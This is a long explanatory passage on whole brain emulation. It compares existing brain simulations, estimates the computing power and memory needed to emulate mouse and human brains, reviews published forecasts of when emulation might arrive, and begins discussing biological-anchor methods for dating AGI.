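No complete mouse connectome exists, so modellers simulate only regions of the brain or estimate the wiring. The Allen Institute describes a model of about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, or 0.3% of the brain. Its builders measured many types of neuron in detail but used statistical rules to set the connections, such as how often one type connects to another at a given distance. In 2025, the institute and Japanese partners used the same general approach to simulate about nine million neurons, roughly a whole mouse cortex, on the Fugaku supercomputer.

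The MICrONS cubic millimetre is a dataset rather than a model. Modellers can use it to replace statistical wiring rules with real connections and to compare their simulations with the recorded activity of the same neurons. The dataset alone is not enough to simulate a working piece of brain, because many of the fibres that carry input to its neurons come from outside the cube. Modellers have to invent those inputs or infer them from the recordings.

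A group at Stanford University has built what it calls a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers trained an artificial neural network on recordings of neurons in mice watching films, and it can predict how those neurons will respond to new films and to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as moving dots. Its predictions are far more accurate than those of most models built from the brain's wiring. But it is a simulation, not an emulation, because its internal connections come from training. Researchers can use it to plan experiments, but they can't use it to test the effect of removing a particular synapse, because it doesn't represent individual synapses.

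### Human-sized simulations

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so it would have taken about ten hours.

The Fudan model's neurons were simple spiking units. Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation closely reproduced the MRI signals of a resting brain, but those signals are so coarse that many different wirings could match them. The Fudan model has about 675,000 times as many neurons as Shiu and colleagues' fly model, but only the fly model can predict what a particular neuron does.

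Researchers in this field have mistaken size for progress before. The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex in 2015. The model neurons had detailed branches and ion channels, but the researchers had no connectome, so software placed synapses where branches came close together. The model reproduced some general patterns of cortical activity. It produced no behaviour to test because the simulated cortex was not connected to senses or muscles.

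Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, helped launch the much larger Human Brain Project in 2013. According to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), the project promised to simulate a human brain within a decade, 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter against it in 2014, and it closed in 2023 without reaching the goal. More computing power would not have been enough, because no one knew how the neurons were connected, and no one knows today.

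### How the models score

Zanichelli and colleagues set five requirements for a minimal brain emulation. For each animal that has been modeled, the table shows which of these requirements the strongest model meets.

| Model | Nearly all neurons | Accurate connectome | Varied cell types | Point neurons or better | Time scale of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | No, 45% | Yes, with fitted strengths | Partly | Yes | Yes |
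| Fly (Shiu and colleagues) | Borderline, 91% | Yes | Only excitatory and inhibitory | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse visual cortex (Allen Institute) | No, 0.3% | No, statistical rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human (Fudan University) | Yes | No, guessed from MRI | Very few | Yes | Yes |

The fly model comes closest to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria. Its 127,400 neurons are 91% of the 139,255 in the finished FlyWire map, which meets their 90% threshold but not the 95% threshold on their website. Its clearest failure is that all its neurons have the same electrical properties. Eon's virtual fly gets the same score because adding a body does not change the brain model.

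Zanichelli and colleagues also rated published models from 0 to 3 on ten qualities. None scored highly on all ten, and some qualities were missing from every model. Shiu co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon, but the ratings are not favorable to his field.

To correct the fly model's failure on cell types, researchers would need electrical measurements from many more kinds of fly neuron. They usually get these by guiding a fine glass electrode onto one living cell at a time, and a fly's brain has thousands of cell types.

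## How much computing power would each need?

An emulation has to reproduce what a brain's neurons and synapses do from moment to moment, so the computing power it needs depends on how many there are and how short the model's time steps are. AGI only has to do the same work as a brain, by whatever method takes the least computation. Typical estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain are about 10,000 times higher than those for doing the same work, even when the emulation leaves out molecular detail.

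Computing power for both is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic. It also has circuits called tensor cores that reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when multiplying large blocks of numbers. Such multiplications take up most of an AI model's running time, but not a brain simulation's, because each neuron connects to its own scattered set of others.

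### From neurons to operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom give formulas for two ways of running a brain model. A time-driven simulation advances in small fixed steps and updates every neuron at each step. One second of brain time costs about

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *dt* is the length of a time step in seconds, *F* is the number of times a neuron fires per second, and *p* is the number of synapses per neuron. *c_U* is the amount of computation needed to update a neuron once, and *c_P* is the amount needed to deliver a spike across one synapse.

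An event-driven simulation leaves a neuron alone until a spike reaches it, then calculates what has changed since the last one. It costs about

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

where c_S is the cost of working out when the neuron will next fire and c_Q the cost of keeping a queue of future spikes.

If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, it also receives about 10,000 spikes a second. An event-driven program, which updates a neuron whenever a spike arrives, therefore updates each neuron about 10,000 times a second. A time-driven program, which updates every neuron at every step, does the same number of updates if each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so neither method has much advantage.

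That changes if the model includes the way real synapses weaken or strengthen for a fraction of a second after use. A time-driven program then has to update every synapse at every step. In the same example, it would do 10,000 updates for each spike that crosses a synapse, and an event-driven program could skip nearly all of them.

For whole human brains, the roadmap uses a simpler method, multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, the parts are compartments, which are pieces of neuron short enough to have a single voltage.

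| Level | Parts × operations × steps per second | FLOP/s in the roadmap | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |

The level 4 inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these numbers "quite debatable", so an error of that size hardly matters. Going from level 4 to level 5 matters much more, because it multiplies the computation needed by at least a thousand while barely changing the memory. A virtual body and surroundings would add little, since Sandberg and Bostrom think several hundred trillion FLOP/s would be enough for an environment that convinces all the senses.

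Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost of a model between levels 4 and 5. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the spike, and each synapse has a store of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. With 0.1-millisecond steps, a human brain would need:

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 operations × 10⁴ steps per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

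The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. This is close to the corrected level 4 figure partly by coincidence, because the newer calculation uses about a sixth as many synapses and ten times as many steps.

The number of synapses is uncertain too. The 170 trillion used here is barely more than one estimate for the neocortex alone (164 trillion), and estimates for the whole brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. At the top of that range, the computing power needed would be about six times as high. The model also leaves out long-term plasticity.

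### Why memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic

At 16 bytes per synapse, the five-compartment model has to keep about 2.7 petabytes of changing numbers in fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so just holding these numbers would take 34,000 chips.

Reading the synapse data from memory is harder. An H100 can read all its memory about 37 times a second, but a time-driven simulation needs to do so 10,000 times a second. Engineers could put fewer synapses on each chip so that each has less to read, but they would then need about nine million chips, compared with 209,000 for the arithmetic. Even if reusing data reduced the reading tenfold, memory speed would still be a tighter limit than arithmetic.

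Simulating a network the size of a human brain is much easier when its wiring doesn't have to match a real brain's. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days for one second of brain time. Instead of storing the connections, his program regenerated them as needed. An emulation has to store its connections, because they come from a scan and no short formula generates them. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that describing a human brain's wiring alone takes about two petabytes, at 100 bits per synapse.

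Chips also have to send spikes to one another. Schons says the Fudan University simulation was slow mainly because its 14,000 chips spent much of their time waiting for data from other chips.

In 2006, researchers simulated 22 million neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer, and one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to run. In that time the machine could have done about six million operations per synapse, compared with a theoretical count of 80,000 for the five-compartment model. The two models differ, but a count based on equations alone clearly underestimates the computing power that real programs need.

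Faster chips alone will not solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

### From nine million chips to 40,000

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips to run in real time. This assumes that synapses are updated only when a neuron fires. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse then needs about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because their voltages change continuously and must be updated at every time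 step. About 5,000 chips could do all this arithmetic.

The number of chips then depends on how much memory the synapses take up:

1. Adding long-term plasticity doubles the data per synapse, to about 5 petabytes in total.
2. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, which fills roughly 40,000 chips.
3. Deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to 2 petabytes (about 20,000 chips) or 1 petabyte (about 10,000).

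The essay describes its detailed calculation, made with help from the AI model Claude, as rough. The upper figure is better supported, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing most of its synapses. A model without those synapses would also no longer follow an accurate connectome, which a minimal brain emulation has to do.

Even 40,000 chips may be too few, because memory speed could be the limit. The essay assumes that each spike makes a chip read and rewrite 64 bytes per synapse, and that chips reach only 10–30% of their top memory speed when the data are scattered. On those assumptions, memory speed alone would require 12,000 to 36,000 chips at one spike per second per neuron, and 36,000 to 109,000 at three. Neurons recorded in human patients typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second.

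Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips for a human, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on the same 2025 report.

More hardware would not make an emulation think much faster. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Since a step represents 100 microseconds of brain time, the emulation could run at most nine times faster than a brain, even if messages between chips took no time. The essay's estimate is about five times. To run a hundred times faster than a brain, the emulation would have to finish each step in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

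Neuromorphic chips, which have event-driven circuits, might do better. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain would need about 75 such systems for its neurons but more than 1,300 for its synapses. Engineers in this field still compare their machines on far smaller networks. Senk (2026), for example, describes a race to run a 2014 model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface.

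### What a mouse would need

Published estimates for emulating a mouse brain agree on memory but not on processing speed. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* estimates that a neuron with its synapses needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 million to 10 million operations per second. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, the total is 70 gigabytes to 7 terabytes and 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 1 to 2 terabytes, which is within Schons's range, but 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is at least seven times the top of his range.

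The figures probably differ because they treat synapses differently. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain has about 2.2 × 10¹¹ of them, or 3,100 per neuron. Updating them all 10,000 times a second takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that a mouse has 0.1% of a human's synapses gives a similar result, 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. With event-driven synapses and one spike per second, however, each five-compartment neuron would need only about 3.8 million operations per second, which is within Schons's range. The whole brain would then need 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

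Four H100s could do that much arithmetic, but memory again determines how many chips are needed. Schons's figure of about 20 chips for a mouse is consistent with a memory requirement of 1 to 2 terabytes. At 16 bytes per synapse, the emulation would need 44 chips, and twice as many with long-term plasticity. A time-driven version would need about 270 chips for its arithmetic and thousands to read its memory fast enough. A well-funded laboratory could therefore run a mouse emulation today if it used event-driven synapses and had a model of the mouse brain.

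### Matching what the brain does

In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. He started with the retina because scientists knew roughly what it did and programmers had written robot vision software that did something similar. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

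This method doesn't require knowing how neurons work, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per gram as the retina. It also requires a complete list of what the retina does. If the retina does ten times as much as Moravec's programs did, the estimate for the whole brain is ten times too low.

Joe Carlsmith made a much fuller study in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He compared four methods:

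- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
- The functional method takes an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses physics, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to cap what the brain could be computing.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that the brain can move around as evidence of how much it can compute.

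The simplest mechanistic estimate counts spikes crossing synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each spike needs 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and ten operations per spike, the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed at under 10%. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar conclusion, based on comparing AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar tasks, that machines running at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

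The amounts of computing power needed to copy the brain and to match it are closer than they look. The five-compartment model's event-driven synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range because it comes from the same calculation, with 100 operations per spike. Most of the remaining difference comes from solving the neurons' electrical equations 10,000 times a second. If a simpler neuron model is good enough, much of that computation is unnecessary.

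Engineers might also reduce the computing power needed by training an ordinary neural network to imitate a running emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says this would probably work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it would capture how someone's beliefs and memories change over months. Even if it worked, the imitation would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal workings would no longer be the brain's.

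None of these estimates is a strict minimum or maximum for AGI. A machine might need less computation than a brain, since brains are made of slow, noisy cells and much of what they do, such as controlling the body, isn't required for office work. It might need more if engineers never find methods as efficient as the brain's.

### Comparison with current machines

The table counts arithmetic only. It uses the H100's tensor-core speed for matching the brain's abilities and its ordinary speed for copying the brain.

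| Estimate for a human brain | FLOP/s | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 10¹⁴ | less than 1 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, synapse-counting range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 0.01–100 |
| Five-compartment model, event-driven synapses | 3 × 10¹⁷ | about 5,000 |
| Roadmap level 4, as printed | 10¹⁸ | about 15,000 |
| Five-compartment model, time-driven | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 209,000 |
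| Roadmap level 5 | 10²² | about 150 million |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10²⁵ | about 150 billion |

Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, started with 100,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues give it a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, including the tensor cores. Without them, its peak was about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half of what the time-driven model needs. Its 8 petabytes of fast memory would have been enough for the event-driven model, even with long-term plasticity and no deleted synapses. The El Capitan supercomputer, with 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, would also have just enough memory.

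A level 5 emulation would need far more computing power than is available. One forecast puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, roughly a quarter of what the level 5 arithmetic requires. The same chips could run about 2,000 of the event-driven emulations, at 20,000 chips each, if they did nothing else.

### Why hardware is not enough

Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and still hasn't been emulated well, so computing power can't be what has held back emulation of the worm. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media* page for the 2025 report names experimental data as the bottleneck. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a model of a human brain would have almost 10¹⁵ parameters, several hundred times as many as the largest AI models of 2025, and more chips would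 not supply the values of those parameters.

Finding those values would also take computing power, which the estimates above don't include. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for it because the amount depends so heavily on the model, the data and the method. Fitting a model may require running a simulation many times and adjusting it after each run, so it could take much more computing power than running the finished emulation.

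AGI doesn't require measurements of a brain, but it does require a suitable algorithm as well as enough hardware. The Roadrunner supercomputer reached just over 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008, about the same as Carlsmith's central estimate, but no one could have made it do a person's job because no one knew what program to run. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create. A system that learns also has to be trained, which takes far more computation than running the trained system for a second or even a day.

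## When might a human brain be emulated?

Published forecasts put the first human brain emulation between the late 2040s and the 2120s. The forecasters make different assumptions about how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computing gets cheaper and how long the neuroscience will take. Some also forecast a harder kind of emulation than others do.

### The roadmap's hardware dates

The 2008 roadmap has specific dates only for hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail and calculated when $1 million would buy it. They used two price trends, in which processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

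| Level of detail | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, by the roadmap's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6, metabolome | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The printed supercomputer dates seem to be a mistake, because they match the formula only if the project spends $100 million. That is roughly the cost of the Roadrunner supercomputer, which Sandberg and Bostrom used as the starting point for this trend. With $1 billion instead of $1 million, a project could buy the hardware about 19 years earlier on the ordinary trend and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend.

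Sandberg and Bostrom called these the earliest possible dates. They assumed that Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power per dollar, would continue unchanged. A project that could afford the computer would still need to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model, and the roadmap gives no dates for either. Sandberg and Bostrom came closest to forecasting emulation when they wrote that, if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulations "should be possible before mid-century", with emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

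Computing has since become cheaper at a rate between the two trends. In 2022 Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first officially ranked machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for level 4. The same money would have bought more than 30 times as much computing power by then on the supercomputer trend, but less than a third as much on the ordinary trend.

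### Sandberg's 2014 model

A computer model that Sandberg described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gave a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this estimate to the roadmap, but the roadmap predates the model and does not contain the estimate.

A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg's program ran 100,000 scenarios. Each run has seven steps:

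1. Choose a level of detail at random, usually within one level of detailed electrophysiology (level 5). This determines how much computing power the emulation needs.
2. Choose a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Choose a future trend for computing power per dollar, by taking a random sample of historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve to it. The curve rises quickly and then levels off.
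4. Find the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power. This is the hardware date.
5. Choose a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
6. Add a random number of years for scanning, typically around ten, to get the scanning date. Separately, add a much more variable number of years for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30, to get the neuroscience date.
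7. Take the latest of the three dates. Emulation arrives then, because it needs all three.

For example, suppose that in one run the emulation is at level 5, which needs 10²² operations per second, and the budget is $100 million. The project can buy its computer once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ operations per second. If a dollar bought 10⁹ in 2014 and the figure grows tenfold every eight years, that takes 40 years, so the hardware is ready in 2054. Suppose also that serious scanning work begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 31. Scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2061, so the emulation arrives in 2061, when the last of the three is ready.

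If the run had used level 6, the computer would have needed to be a thousand times as powerful. That would have taken another 24 years, so the hardware would not have been ready until 2078.

The table shows the results for three versions of the computing trend. The dates cover only the runs in which emulation eventually arrives.

| Computing trend | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Runs that never succeed |
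|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data (version 1.2) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve with no ceiling | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

In version 1.2, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Only 2.4% of successful runs produced an emulation before 2040. In the failed runs, computing power levelled off before anyone could afford enough of it. The chance of an emulation by 2064 is 50% among the successful runs and 40% among all runs. Both figures assume that the neuroscience problem has a solution, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability that it doesn't.

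People still quote the older median of 2059, which was based on a dataset that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. It is no more optimistic than 2064, despite the earlier date. With the older data, computing power usually levelled off much sooner, so about half the runs never reached emulation. Most of these runs needed a lot of computing power and would have finished late, so excluding them made the median earlier. Across all runs, the older version gave only about a 25% chance of emulation by 2059 and never more than 49%.

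### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-curve when discussing the version with the older data. In that version, computing power per dollar levels off, and the cost of computing comes close to a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that costs might fall more slowly in future, but he found it very implausible that they would soon stop falling for good, especially while artificial computers were still far more expensive than brains, which seem far from optimal themselves. He also pointed out that if the maximum budget never grows, economic growth must have stopped too.

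Hanson's criticism is a good reason to ignore the 20% of runs that never succeed, a figure Sandberg says not to treat as a serious estimate. But removing the S-curve's limit doesn't necessarily make emulation arrive sooner. When Sandberg replaced the S-curve with a simple exponential, the median moved to 2115, because the exponential followed the slow average growth of many decades and missed the faster growth since 2000. A curve with the faster growth and no limit would give earlier hardware dates, and the result would then depend more on scanning and neuroscience.

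Hanson was also right about the budget. The 100,000 AI chips in xAI's Colossus cluster already cost more than Sandberg's maximum of $1 billion. In the worked example, a budget of $10 billion would move the hardware date from 2054 to 2038, but the neuroscience needed for the emulation would still not be ready until 2061. The model also leaves out the price of electricity. In some runs, the first emulation would use more electricity than the world produced when Sandberg was writing, so some of the hardware dates are probably too early.

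The neuroscience date has the weakest support. Sandberg could compare scanning to other large engineering projects, such as sequencing the human genome. He had no similar comparison for turning a scan into a working model, because researchers won't know what kind of problem it is until they have solved much of it. He says the forecast largely combines his own guesses.

The model is more useful for showing how much warning people would get. If hardware arrives last, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, and people will see human emulation coming. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come after decades of little apparent progress. By then, computers might be powerful enough to run a great many human emulations almost immediately.

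### What other forecasters expect

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether WBE would exist by 2063. They thought the two biggest uncertainties were whether engineers would develop tiny probes to record from inside a living brain, and whether the culture around WBE would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve WBE and use it fairly cooperatively.

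This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of four scenarios could have a probability of only 30%. The claim also depends partly on the probes, which are still at an early stage.

In a 2024 survey on memory by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance that a human brain would be emulated by 2125. Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10% and 90% confident, and answered the same questions for a worm and a mouse.

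Schons is far more optimistic. In 2026 he estimated that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a mouse brain could follow in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s.

| Animal | Surveyed neuroscientists: 10%, 50% and 90% confidence | Schons's date | Schons's budget |
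|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035, 2045, 2055 | – | – |
| Fruit fly or fish larva | – | 2029–2034 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 2045, 2065, 2095 | 2030s | about $1 billion |
| Human | 2075, 2125, 2200 | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

Schons calls his budgets and dates for the mouse and the human optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A human emulation might therefore arrive as late as the 2090s and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even his central budget depends on prices continuing to fall, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. He also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much, because so much of the work involves physically handling tissue.

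Schons and the neuroscientists gave different dates partly because they were forecasting different things. Schons means a generic emulation, whereas the survey defined an emulation as a copy whose responses are indistinguishable from those of the particular brain it came from. That is closer to an individual emulation, which Schons considers a further and more speculative step. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because the survey's median date for a worm is 2045, and individual memories matter much less in a worm.

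The survey's figure of 2125 is also imprecise, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of ever achieving human emulation below 10%.

Muir, writing for the Allen Institute, says scientists now believe that human emulation is a matter of "when, not if", and that it is probably a few decades away. The article adds little independent support for Schons's dates, because it is about the 2025 report that he led.

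### How past forecasts have done

The best-known forecast failed. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reports that Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009 that he would simulate a human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded. In 2019 there was neither a simulated brain nor a hologram. Markram blamed "political resistance" for slowing the work considerably and gave no new date.

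Markram had already moved his predicted date once. In a *Scientific American* article (Markram, 2012), he wrote that the first simulations of the human brain could be running by the end of the decade, but a chart in the article gave 2014 for a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human brain. In 2015, his Blue Brain Project's model covered only about one in 6,500 of a rat's neurons.

The chart plotted each simulated brain against the computing power it would need, under the heading "More Computer = More Brain". Markram expected computers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for his human simulation, around 2020. The Frontier supercomputer reached that speed in 2022, so his hardware forecast was quite good. His forecast for the brain failed because he planned to work out the wiring from general rules of brain development instead of measuring it, and his team never found rules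 good enough to do that for a whole brain.

Failures like this have made other experts cautious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports the view that the field's record makes WBE unlikely in the near term. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project's failure to achieve many of its goals. Markram's record is a good reason to distrust dates based only on computing power, but it is weaker evidence against Schons, who focuses mainly on estimating the cost of measurements.

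The roadmap is harder to mark, because Sandberg and Bostrom put its milestones in order without dating them. Eighteen years later, researchers have reached few of them:

- **Deciding the level of detail.** Neuroscientists still disagree about which level is enough.
- **A complete inventory of a small nervous system.** The worm's wiring is known, but the electrical properties of most of its neurons and synapses are not.
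- **An automatic pipeline from tissue to working model.** Software now does most of the tracing, but people still correct it and choose many of the model's settings.
- **A partial emulation built from a scan.** Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly's feeding circuit comes close, although all its neurons have the same electrical properties.
- **Emulations of a worm, an insect that learns, a mouse, a larger mammal and a human.** Nobody has achieved any of these.

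In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and they thought computers were already powerful enough for a honey bee. Researchers have tried, but they still haven't succeeded with a worm. Their roadmap's conditional forecast puts the emulation of simple mammals "one to two decades" before mid-century, which means the 2030s, so it isn't due yet. Brain mapping is behind that schedule. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

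### Why the dates differ so much

The estimated date for sufficient hardware can change by decades depending on the level of detail. On the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, going from level 4 to level 5 adds 26 years, and going to level 6 adds another 19. How fast computing gets cheaper matters about as much. At level 5, the faster trend gives 2041 and the slower one gives 2068.

Neither matters much if a fairly simple model is good enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that existing computers could run a human emulation with five-compartment neurons. Hardware would then no longer delay emulation in Sandberg's model, and his median would be earlier than 2064, since the runs in which scanning or neuroscience arrived last tended to finish sooner. But the new median would depend almost entirely on his guess about neuroscience.

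Funding explains some of the remaining disagreement. Schons's dates assume that somebody pays for each stage, starting with about $100 million for a small brain. The neuroscientists were asked when an emulation would exist, so they also had to guess whether anyone would pay for it. Few people work on brain emulation today, so a large new project could bring the date forward considerably. AGI could do the same if it took over much of the research.

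Some of this disagreement should be settled fairly soon. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva by about 2034, eleven years before the median neuroscientist expects even odds of an emulated worm. If he is right, the neuroscientists' later dates will also look too pessimistic. If there is still no such emulation by 2040, a human emulation in the late 2040s will be very unlikely, because Schons's schedule depends on emulating a small brain first.

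## How do forecasters calculate a date for AGI?

Forecasters usually calculate a date for AGI by choosing a quantity that is growing, deciding how much of it AGI would take, and extending the trend to that level. The quantity may be the computation used to train a system, the length of the tasks AI can finish, or the speed of AI research. Forecasters can measure each quantity's growth much better than the level AGI would take, because nobody knows what amount of computation or length of task corresponds to AGI.

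### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra developed the best-known version of the computation method in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted a date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then looked for the first year in which

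budget × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress ≥ training computation

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have reduced the computation needed since the starting year. If the left side grows *g*-fold every year, then

date = start + log(needed / affordable now) / log(g)

Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, over about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's language model PaLM passed that in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's synapse-counting range, the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have since passed as well.

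PaLM was not AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. This refutes the simplest form of the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. Unlike a neural network, which starts from random numbers, a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. If Carlsmith is right that people learn with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a machine with better algorithms might still reach AGI with about that much.

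| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training computation | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain running for about 32 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network | A brain-sized network, with enough examples to train it | roughly 10³⁰ to beyond 10³⁶ FLOP | 65% |
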